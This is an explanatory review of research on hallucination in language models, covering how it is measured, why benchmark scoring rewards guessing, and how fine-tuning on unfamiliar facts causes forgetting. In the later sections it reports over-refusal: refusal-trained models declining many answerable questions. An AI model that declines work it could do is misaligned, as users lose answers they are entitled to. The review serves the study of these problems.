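# How fine-tuning, prompting and explanation methods reduce hallucination in language models, and what they cost

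## What is a hallucination, and how is a reduction measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They write fluently about almost anything, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations, a term borrowed loosely from psychology, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a typical example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

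As a working definition, a hallucination is a false or unsupported claim that a model presents as fact. Fiction that a user asks for and guesses that the model labels as guesses don't count, because the model doesn't present them as fact. A claim can count as unsupported under either of two standards.

A claim is factually correct if it agrees with the world. It is faithful to its source if it agrees with a document that the user or a search system supplies, whether or not the document is right. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of some office, and a user who asks who holds it today. If the model copies the name from the passage, its answer is faithful but false. If it gives the newer name from memory, its answer is true but the passage doesn't support it. A method can improve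 factual correctness and damage source faithfulness, or the reverse. Huang points out that a technique that makes a model rely more on a passage will also make it reproduce a wrong date in that passage more reliably.

Published work doesn't distinguish the two consistently. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, count anything added to the source as an "extrinsic" hallucination, even if it is true. Kalai and colleagues use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. The same true sentence can therefore count as a hallucination in one study and a correct answer in another. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their results, partly because the definitions and outcome measures differed too much.

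### How a model is made, and why it guesses

In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers train a neural network on an enormous amount of text. They adjust its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its behaviour) so that it gets better at predicting the next word. The resulting base model can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The information it can reproduce from its weights, without looking anything up, is its parametric knowledge.

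Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

Surveys list many causes of hallucination, which Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, sort into problems of data, training and use. Kalai and colleagues argue that clean data would not solve the problem, even though the internet is full of mistakes. Their argument, which appeared in revised form in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares writing with an easier task.

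Take all the plausible texts of some kind, say statements about birthdays, and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Assume the training text contains no errors at all. The easier task is to look at a statement and say whether it is valid. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, and half come at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text: accept the statement if that probability is above $1/|E|$, and otherwise reject it. Kalai and colleagues prove that

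$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{valid?}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where err is the probability that the model writes an error and $\text{err}_{\text{valid?}}$ is how often it fails the easier test. The factor of two is less mysterious than it looks. A false statement that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes that statement with probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as much. The term $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many ways to be wrong, and for any one person there are 364 wrong birthdays.

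The remaining term, $\delta$, concerns calibration. Calibration generally means that stated probabilities match how often things turn out true, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Here $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the total that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining pushes this gap toward zero, because if a gap remained, rescaling those probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

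A base model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write false ones. A name doesn't predict a birthday, so the model can learn the date only if it appears often enough in the training text. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. If 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Capitals of countries appear thousands of times, and models rarely get them wrong.

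Hallucination is still not inevitable in a finished assistant. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated in the sense above. Kalai and colleagues accept the odd-sounding consequence that a well-behaved assistant should be poorly calibrated.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by training simple word-pair models on facts about films and varying the share of facts that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. They also fine-tuned larger models on biographies and deliberately worsened their calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the examples. Hallucination fell by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The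 effect was in the direction the theory predicts, but its size varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns decline to use the bound as a formula. Their caution seems wise, because film credits are very different from the data used to pretrain commercial models.

Models can also hallucinate when they know the relevant facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a detail that ruled one out. A simple version describes a major physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity and offers Einstein and Fermi as the options. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the models had to answer with only a name. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately, so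 it had the knowledge but did not apply it. Teaching a model more facts or training it to admit gaps in its knowledge won't fix such errors.

### Why guessing survives later training

Post-training could in principle remove the guesses that pretraining leaves behind, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they persist because most tests of language models reward guessing. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining earns zero. However uncertain the model is, some answer always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even its scoring guide may rate such an admission below a fair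 answer that contains hallucinations.

Developers choose their data, training methods and final models with these scores in mind. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini by accuracy because it got 20.6% right, compared with 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest.

This argument is logically hard to fault, at least for multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that it is a little weaker for open questions, where a guess beats abstention only if the model has some signal about the answer. The evidence about what causes the behaviour is weaker. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors, missing knowledge and the incentive to answer, but do not separate them experimentally. In a more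 direct test, *KARL* (2026) found that RL with plain right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy and eliminated abstention. That result concerns a reward used in training. It is plausible that public leaderboards have the same effect by influencing developers' choices, but Kalai and colleagues infer this from the scoring rules.

### What the methods change, and what they cost

Methods for reducing hallucination fall into three families. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by training it further on chosen examples or rewards. Prompting changes only the input, for instance by adding an instruction to abstain when unsure or to check a draft. Explanation methods, often called explainable AI, use the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. They read the activations for signs that a claim is false, or alter them while the model runs, which researchers call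 steering. The families can overlap, as when a developer uses a signal from the activations as a reward for fine-tuning.

The usual alternative is retrieval, in which a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them instead of from memory. Retrieval supplies facts that the model's weights lack, but the search can return outdated documents, and the model can fail to use good ones.

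All of these methods have drawbacks. The first to check is their effect on performance, including how many correct answers are lost and whether other abilities are harmed.

Another drawback is reduced interpretability, meaning that people are less able to inspect why the system gave its answer. Another kind of faithfulness matters here, called explanation faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the answer. A clear, sensible explanation may have very little of it.

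Methods also differ in scalability, meaning how easily they extend to more questions, larger models and new subjects. This depends on the resources available, and Huang notes that access to the weights, labelled examples, a search service and repeated runs of the model are all separate resources. A developer fine-tunes a model once, while a prompt that makes the model answer five times and compare the results adds computation to every question.

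### Counting errors

"Hallucinations fell by half" can mean several things, and the differences matter most when a model is allowed to abstain by declining to answer or saying it doesn't know. Suppose two models are given the same 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 58 right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 30.

| Measure | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
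| Coverage | attempts ÷ all questions | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 58% |
| Errors per question | wrong ÷ all questions | 40% | 12% |
| Errors per attempt | wrong ÷ attempts | 40% | 17% |
| Errors as a share of questions not answered correctly | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 100% | 29% |
| Correct minus wrong | right − wrong | 20 | 46 |

Model A is two points more accurate than Model B but does worse on every measure that counts errors. If B is a modified version of A, its developer could truthfully report a 70% cut in errors per question or a 57% cut per attempt.

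Errors per attempt is the better measure of whether a model abstains on the questions it would otherwise get wrong. If A had abstained on 30 questions at random, it would have ended with about 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones. Its errors per question would have dropped from 40% to 28%, but its errors per attempt would have stayed at 40%. B gave only two fewer correct answers than A and 28 fewer wrong ones, so its abstentions were far better than random.

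*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, calls the measure that gave model A 100% the hallucination rate (with partly correct answers added to the denominator). It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. A model that always answers and is never partly correct therefore scores 100% even if it gets 99 questions right and one wrong. A low rate can mislead too. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was just 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it answered correctly.

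The main score of AA-Omniscience, correct answers minus wrong ones, can also mislead. A model that abstains on every question scores zero, and Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. The score means little unless it is reported with coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

Whether a method appears to help can depend on the measure. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its number of correct answers minus wrong answers, per 100 questions, from 5 to 28. Both measures changed in the same directions for the other three models.

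*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) raises the question of whether a changed score reflects a change in ability or only in the threshold for answering. Declining a question that the model could have answered correctly is called over-abstention, and one way to detect it is to make the model guess. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that abstaining would earn nothing, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's under the same instruction, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Abstention had therefore been hiding roughly one correct answer for every ten wrong ones.

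Methods that only detect false claims need a different measure because a detector produces a suspicion score instead of an answer. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a random false claim a higher score than a random true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC alone doesn't show how many true claims a detector would wrongly flag, because that depends on the cut-off score chosen for flagging. Calibration error is a poor substitute for any of these measures because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

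### Long answers

A biography or a report can't be simply right or wrong, because it mixes true and false statements, often within a single sentence. The standard approach comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They split a text into atomic claims, each a short statement with one piece of information, and check every claim against a chosen source. The score for a text is the share of its claims that the source supports. The score for a model is the average over the texts it writes:

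$$\text{FActScore} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{supported claims}}{\text{all claims}} \;\middle|\; \text{the model responds}\right]$$

Strictly, this measures agreement with a source, which is a proxy for factual correctness as long as the source is right. The method also assumes that whether the source supports a claim is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these assumptions hold reasonably well for them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps the same assumptions.

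Human annotators checked biographies of 183 people at about $4 per biography. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, which fits the argument about facts that rarely appear in training. PerplexityAI scored only 71.5%, even though it could search the web.

The condition at the end of the formula excludes every prompt on which the model abstains from FActScore. ChatGPT abstained on 14.2% of the biographies and scored 58.3%, while InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, abstained on 0.5% and scored 42.5%. If each refusal counts as zero, ChatGPT drops to 50.0% and InstructGPT to 42.3%, which cuts the gap between them by about half. Counting refusals as zero is harsh, since declining to write about an unfamiliar person is better than making up facts, but leaving them out lets a model raise its score by declining the harder biographies.

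A model can also raise its score by writing less, because Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are wrong more often than early ones. Coverage in long answers therefore includes the number of claims as well as the share of prompts answered. Two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had nearly the same FActScore at the same size, but the larger Vicuna model wrote about 51 claims per biography and the Alpaca models about 17. FActScore doesn't measure this difference, and Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims along with it.

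## Why can fine-tuning on true facts make a model less accurate?

Fine-tuning a model on correct answers can make it get questions wrong that it used to get right, if many of those answers are new to it. Researchers had suspected something like this since at least 2021. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for reproducing every answer in the training set, whether or not the model has any basis for it, so unfamiliar facts might teach it to make things up. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in a controlled experiment.

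### Sorting known facts from unknown ones

They first had to find out which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already had. They used short questions built from Wikidata, an open database of facts, such as who founded an organisation or where a town is. A base model needs a few worked examples to show it the answer format, and its answers vary with the examples. Gekhman and colleagues therefore asked each question with ten different sets of four examples. For each set they recorded the model's top answer and 16 more answers drawn with some randomness. Their method, SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), sorts facts into four groups:

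- HighlyKnown: the top answer is right with every set of examples (24% of the questions).
- MaybeKnown: the top answer is right with some sets but not others (23%).
- WeaklyKnown: the top answer is never right, but at least one of the random ones is (17%).
- Unknown: the model never gives the right answer (36%).

The sorting seems reliable, since the fine-tuned models never got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right. It also takes a lot of computation, with 170 runs of the model for each question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

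Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts. They tested the fine-tuned models on other facts, which the models could only have learned in pretraining. The models answered every test question, so any drop in the number of correct answers meant an equal rise in false ones.

The models learned the Unknown facts slowly. Test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs (passes through the training data), when a model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. The Unknown examples barely reduced accuracy up to that point, but they did more harm with longer training. A model trained only on Unknown facts scored 37.5% at its best stopping point and 25.8% after 50 epochs. On HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

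A linear formula fitted the results well. Test accuracy was about 0.8 points lower for every 10% of the training set that consisted of Unknown facts the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for every 10% that consisted of known facts it had learned. On seven kinds of question that the training data didn't cover, the effects were in the same directions but less than half as large.

These results suggest stopping training early or removing the Unknown examples. Developers can also rewrite training answers to fit what the model already knows, as in *Stick to What You Know* (2026). But keeping only the best-known facts isn't ideal. Training on MaybeKnown facts gave 43.6% test accuracy, compared with 40.5% for HighlyKnown ones, because it helped the model recall facts it had been getting right only some of the time.

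Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training set was Unknown, this raised accuracy on attempted questions from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the share of questions the model attempted fell from 100% to 58.7%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 36 right answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57. With this change, longer training did not reduce accuracy on attempted questions, although the share attempted fell slightly further, to 55.6%.

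### Factual forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) investigated what causes the damage in a follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They fine-tuned three open models, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (weights) and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. They kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training to see whether the models would still recall them.

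In the smallest model, accuracy on these held-out facts peaked at 93% within two epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the Unknown facts, and stopped falling once the model had learned them. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the Unknown facts, held-out accuracy did not fall this way and ended at 95.8%, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. In the two larger models, held-out accuracy ended at 85–86%, 11 to 12 points below that of the same models trained only on known facts.

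Kaplan and colleagues call this factual forgetting. The model had learned a fact but could no longer produce it, though the fact may still be somewhere in the weights. In the birthday errors that Kalai and colleagues describe, the model never learned the fact. Forgetting was more likely for facts the model had learned less well. In the smallest model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell from about 64% to 43%.

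When the smallest model was fine-tuned only on HighlyKnown facts, its accuracy on WeaklyKnown questions fell from roughly 15% to 4–5%. When the training data also included Unknown facts, accuracy stayed near 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training on easily recalled facts makes a model less likely to recall harder ones. This result and the earlier one on MaybeKnown facts are reasons not to filter training data too strictly.

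### Habit, capacity or interference?

There are at least three possible explanations. One is that fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues had favoured this explanation because the damage spread to unrelated kinds of question. Another is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is interference. The network represents similar names with similar activations, so changing its weights to add a fact about one name also alters its answers about others.

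Kaplan and colleagues taught the smallest Qwen model the countries of invented places. The places had either name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, or random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Everything else was the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out facts fell by 39 points. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, for any number of facts from a thousand to a million.

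They also made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with random ones. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's representation of each kind of label was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts with each kind of label.

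| Label | Similarity to real cities | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like label | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The answers hardly mattered. Pairing the places with made-up countries or random codes instead of real countries left the amount of forgetting almost unchanged.

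A simple model of memory shows why similarity would have this effect. Treat the stored facts as a matrix $W$. Each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network, and each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The score of an answer is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new subject $x'$ with answer $a$ changes $W$, and this changes the scores for the old subject $x$ by

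$$\Delta s_y(x) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x'},\, k_x\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first pair of angle brackets measures how much the step favours answer $y$, and the second measures how similar the two keys are. Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of Greece for Milan. Teaching it that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece barely affects Milan.

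A single training step rarely makes the model lose the fact about Milan. The model loses it when the accumulated changes exceed Italy's lead over the next country. That would also explain why MaybeKnown facts, which presumably have smaller leads, suffer more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the keys move during training, although the derivation treats them as fixed. They use the derivation only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, and the predicted order is correct.

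Limited capacity seems unlikely to explain these results, since a million random identifiers did so little harm. The evidence against habit is weaker. The model could originally answer every held-out question, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning makes a model guess more when it doesn't know the answer. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. It reports that models became less able to express uncertainty after fine-tuning with LoRA, a less resource-intensive method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning could therefore cause both interference, which destroys old answers, and a habit of guessing.

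### Two remedies

A developer who wants to teach a model a format or style, and doesn't need it to learn new facts, can train only some of its weights. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers let each position in a text draw on earlier positions, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Earlier research linked the feed-forward layers in particular to stored facts. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, the model learned to answer in the right format but learned almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones.

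If the new facts are wanted, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They fine-tune the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learns the format, and keep a frozen copy as a "teacher". They then train on all the facts, with a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$\text{total penalty} = A + \lambda D$$

$$D = \text{average over positions } j \text{ of }\; \tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}(q_j \,\|\, p_j)$$

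Training minimizes the total, which pushes the model to learn the new answers while changing its other predictions as little as possible. The first term, $A$, is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the training answer. In the second, $p_j$ stands for the probabilities that the model in training gives to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at position $j$, and $q_j$ for the teacher's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and is zero when they are identical. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily this movement is penalized. The temperature $\tau$, which divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, sets how much the comparison concentrates on the most likely tokens. Kaplan and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

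The results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model were:

| Training method | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| LoRA, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Standard, known facts only | none offered | 95.8% |

Self-distillation cut the fall from about 15 points to about 2, while reducing the learning of new facts by roughly one point. It worked about as well in the two larger models. It requires computing the teacher's predictions as well as the model's own. A larger $\lambda$ protects old facts better but slows the learning of new ones. Methods that penalise changes to the weights did much worse, with held-out accuracy between 80% and 83%. That fits the memory model, because limiting the size of a weight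 change does not control which stored facts it disturbs.

Attention-only training may be less reliable in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues remark that in their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, so they had to train just one of its matrices. Their detailed figures come from the smallest model, where training the whole block worked as well as training any single part.

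To test more realistic training data than questions about capitals, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and responses, and used a larger model to find the facts in them. The smallest Qwen model started at about 82% accuracy on 229 held-out questions. With standard fine-tuning, its accuracy rose to 86.9% after three epochs, then fell to 79.5% after five. It ended at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. To measure how well the models followed instructions, a judge model compared their responses with reference answers. It chose the base model's response about 39% of the time, compared with 50.5% after standard fine-tuning, 52.3% after self-distillation and 47.2% after attention-only training.

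These differences are small. The fall from 86.9% to 79.5% is 17 questions, and the judge's ratings of the same base model varied by two points between runs. Stopping standard fine-tuning after three epochs would have preserved the facts just as well. However, the best epoch for following instructions was the fourth, when accuracy on facts had already dropped to 80.3%. Gekhman and colleagues warned that early stopping might work less well when tasks have different best stopping points, and this seems to be an example.

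### Which facts suffer, and where the damage occurs

The share of unknown facts in the whole training set predicts the harm only roughly, because the harm can be concentrated in one type of question. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They further pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts about 2,000 of these people, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of the 2,000 and tested it on the other 1,000. When they replaced the birth-year questions in the fine-tuning set with birth-year questions about people the model hadn't learned about, accuracy on birth years fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about three percentage points.

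A small set of unfamiliar facts of one kind did more harm than the same number of unfamiliar facts mixed with familiar ones of that kind. Adding a few hundred facts about a new subject could therefore do more harm than the overall percentage of unfamiliar facts suggests.

The damage also spreads to questions with similar wording. After Dang and colleagues trained models on a reasoning task about unfamiliar people, performance fell by 16.6% on variations with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7% on variations with the same meaning but different wording. Kaplan and colleagues describe the overlap between names as semantic, but their work is closer to this result than that description suggests, because they made the name Bergadena out of pieces of spelling.

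Some of the lost knowledge can be recovered. Dang and colleagues took training data made up entirely of unfamiliar facts and added familiar ones at the end, as 20% of the total. Accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and was higher than when they shuffled the same examples through the data. Adding only 5% familiar facts also helped. Accuracy recovered even on attributes that the added examples didn't cover, so the method can't have worked just by repeating the lost material.

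Researchers agree less about where in the network the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues point to attention because, after training on unfamiliar people, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering. Adding a penalty that kept the attention layers' outputs near their original values removed much of the damage. But on a test of real-world facts, accuracy improved with the penalty even though attention to the name fell further, which their explanation does not easily account for.

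Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, attribute the forgetting to the feed-forward layers instead. They trained a small, 44-million-parameter model on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. Its recall of the original biographies collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people, yet its attention patterns barely changed. A toy network with no attention layers behaved similarly. Mixing old biographies into the new data reduced how much the model eventually forgot but didn't prevent the initial collapse.

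Kaplan and colleagues found that training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training the whole model, which gives some support to the feed-forward explanation. The two explanations may also be compatible. Changes in the feed-forward layers alter the input to later attention layers, so attention could shift even if the stored facts changed first.

### Fine-tuning as a way to add domain knowledge

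Organisations often fine-tune a model on their own documents, hoping it will learn their products or procedures. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, and 1,260 questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. About 82% of the model's answers to test questions were correct, but nearly half of those contained extra details, and the test questions closely resembled the training ones.

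Porwal and colleagues then checked whether the model had learned 39 functions and parameters from the library. They asked it to describe each one, then name it from a description, then pick it out from similar names. An item had to pass each stage to reach the next.

| Type of name | Total | Described | Named from a description | Picked out from similar names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives away the purpose, such as add_data | 23 | 20 | 9 | 1 |
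| Doesn't give away the purpose, such as test_cache | 16 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The model couldn't describe 13 of the 16 names that didn't give away their purpose. This is more informative than its failure to retrieve any of the other three, because three is such a small sample. Its success with the self-explanatory names seems to have come mostly from reading the names, since it could pick out only one from a list of similar alternatives. Porwal and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset was small and that they tested only the smallest version of Llama 2. They also used the base model to write the reference descriptions.

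More intensive training can produce nearly perfect recall. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, fine-tuned six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts, with a separate run of 30 epochs for each fact. The models recalled 97% to 99.8% of the facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of questions that required chaining two facts. For example, a model might learn that a certain protein occurs in embryos and that a certain drug targets that protein, yet fail to say which drug targets a protein found in embryos.

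The missing step seems to depend on where the information sits in the model. Dai and colleagues copied the model's representation of the subject from one layer to another while it answered, without adding new information. With the best choice of layers, chaining accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper bounds, because they chose the layers by checking which gave the right answer. A training method based on the same idea nearly doubled chaining accuracy in a Qwen model without harming recall.

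Adding facts can also lower a model's scores on general benchmarks. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* found that models learned the most when new facts were mixed with HighlyKnown ones, but this mixture lowered performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Adding a few unknown facts to a large set of known ones could substantially lower scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style test.

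### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Within the range tested, size offers no obvious protection against forgetting. When Dang and colleagues repeated their main experiment on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on the affected attribute fell by 81% and 74% of its original value, compared with a little over half for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They trained the larger models for fewer epochs and in smaller steps, so these figures don't show that forgetting gets worse with size.

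*FineTuneBench* (2024) used OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services to update facts such as medical guidelines in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On average, the models gave the updated answer to only 19% of new questions, and the Gemini models learned almost nothing. Those models are now obsolete, and the test did not measure how many old facts they lost.

It is unclear how much current models forget when fine-tuned on new facts. In the main experiments, at least half the facts in the training sets were unfamiliar, training often lasted dozens of epochs, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. A large model that sees a new fact once or twice, and can reason before answering, may forget much less. Meta has still treated the risk as real. According to Gekhman and colleagues, its developers chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that matched what the model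 had learned in pretraining.

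## Can training data be fitted to what a model already knows?

If unfamiliar facts in training answers cause hallucination, a developer can try to remove them before training. In this approach, called knowledge-aligned fine-tuning, every factual claim in a training answer should be one the base model can already recall, so that the answers teach the model how to respond (how much detail to give, when to decline) without training it to state facts it doesn't know.

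Nobody can look up what a model knows, so each method needs an indirect test of it. The methods differ mainly in the test they use.

### Earlier methods

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every training question once. They added "I am sure" to the training answer if the model was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong. This version still trains the model on unfamiliar answers to the questions it got wrong. A variant, used in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), replaces those answers with an admission of ignorance.

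On three sets of questions that have no valid answer, R-Tuned models declined 87% to 99% of the time, compared with 1% to 35% after ordinary fine-tuning. These tests can't detect excessive refusal, since a model that declined every question would score 100%. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) found that this kind of refusal training makes models decline many questions they could have answered. One reason is that two questions can have nearly identical representations inside the network, even though the training data pairs one with a real answer and the other with "I don't know".

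*DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 7B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, on questions unlike those it trained on. Its rate of correct abstention rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable questions. It was right on 57.4% of the questions it attempted, compared with 60.5% for its baseline model. It had learned to decline more often without getting much better at picking which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites later work in which it carried over poorly.

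In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained a model on its own answers. Their method, FactTune, samples several answers to each prompt, scores them for truth, and then applies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In one version, the score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. The other version needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, a model answers it 20 times, and the score is the share of answers that agree with the most common one.

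In biographies written by Llama-2 7B, the Wikipedia version raised the average number of correct facts from 12.2 to 17.1 and cut incorrect ones from 5.2 to 2.0. The confidence version cut incorrect facts to 2.1 but also lowered correct ones to 11.3. Because a preferred answer can still contain false sentences, a successor, *Mask-DPO* (2025), trains the model only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer.

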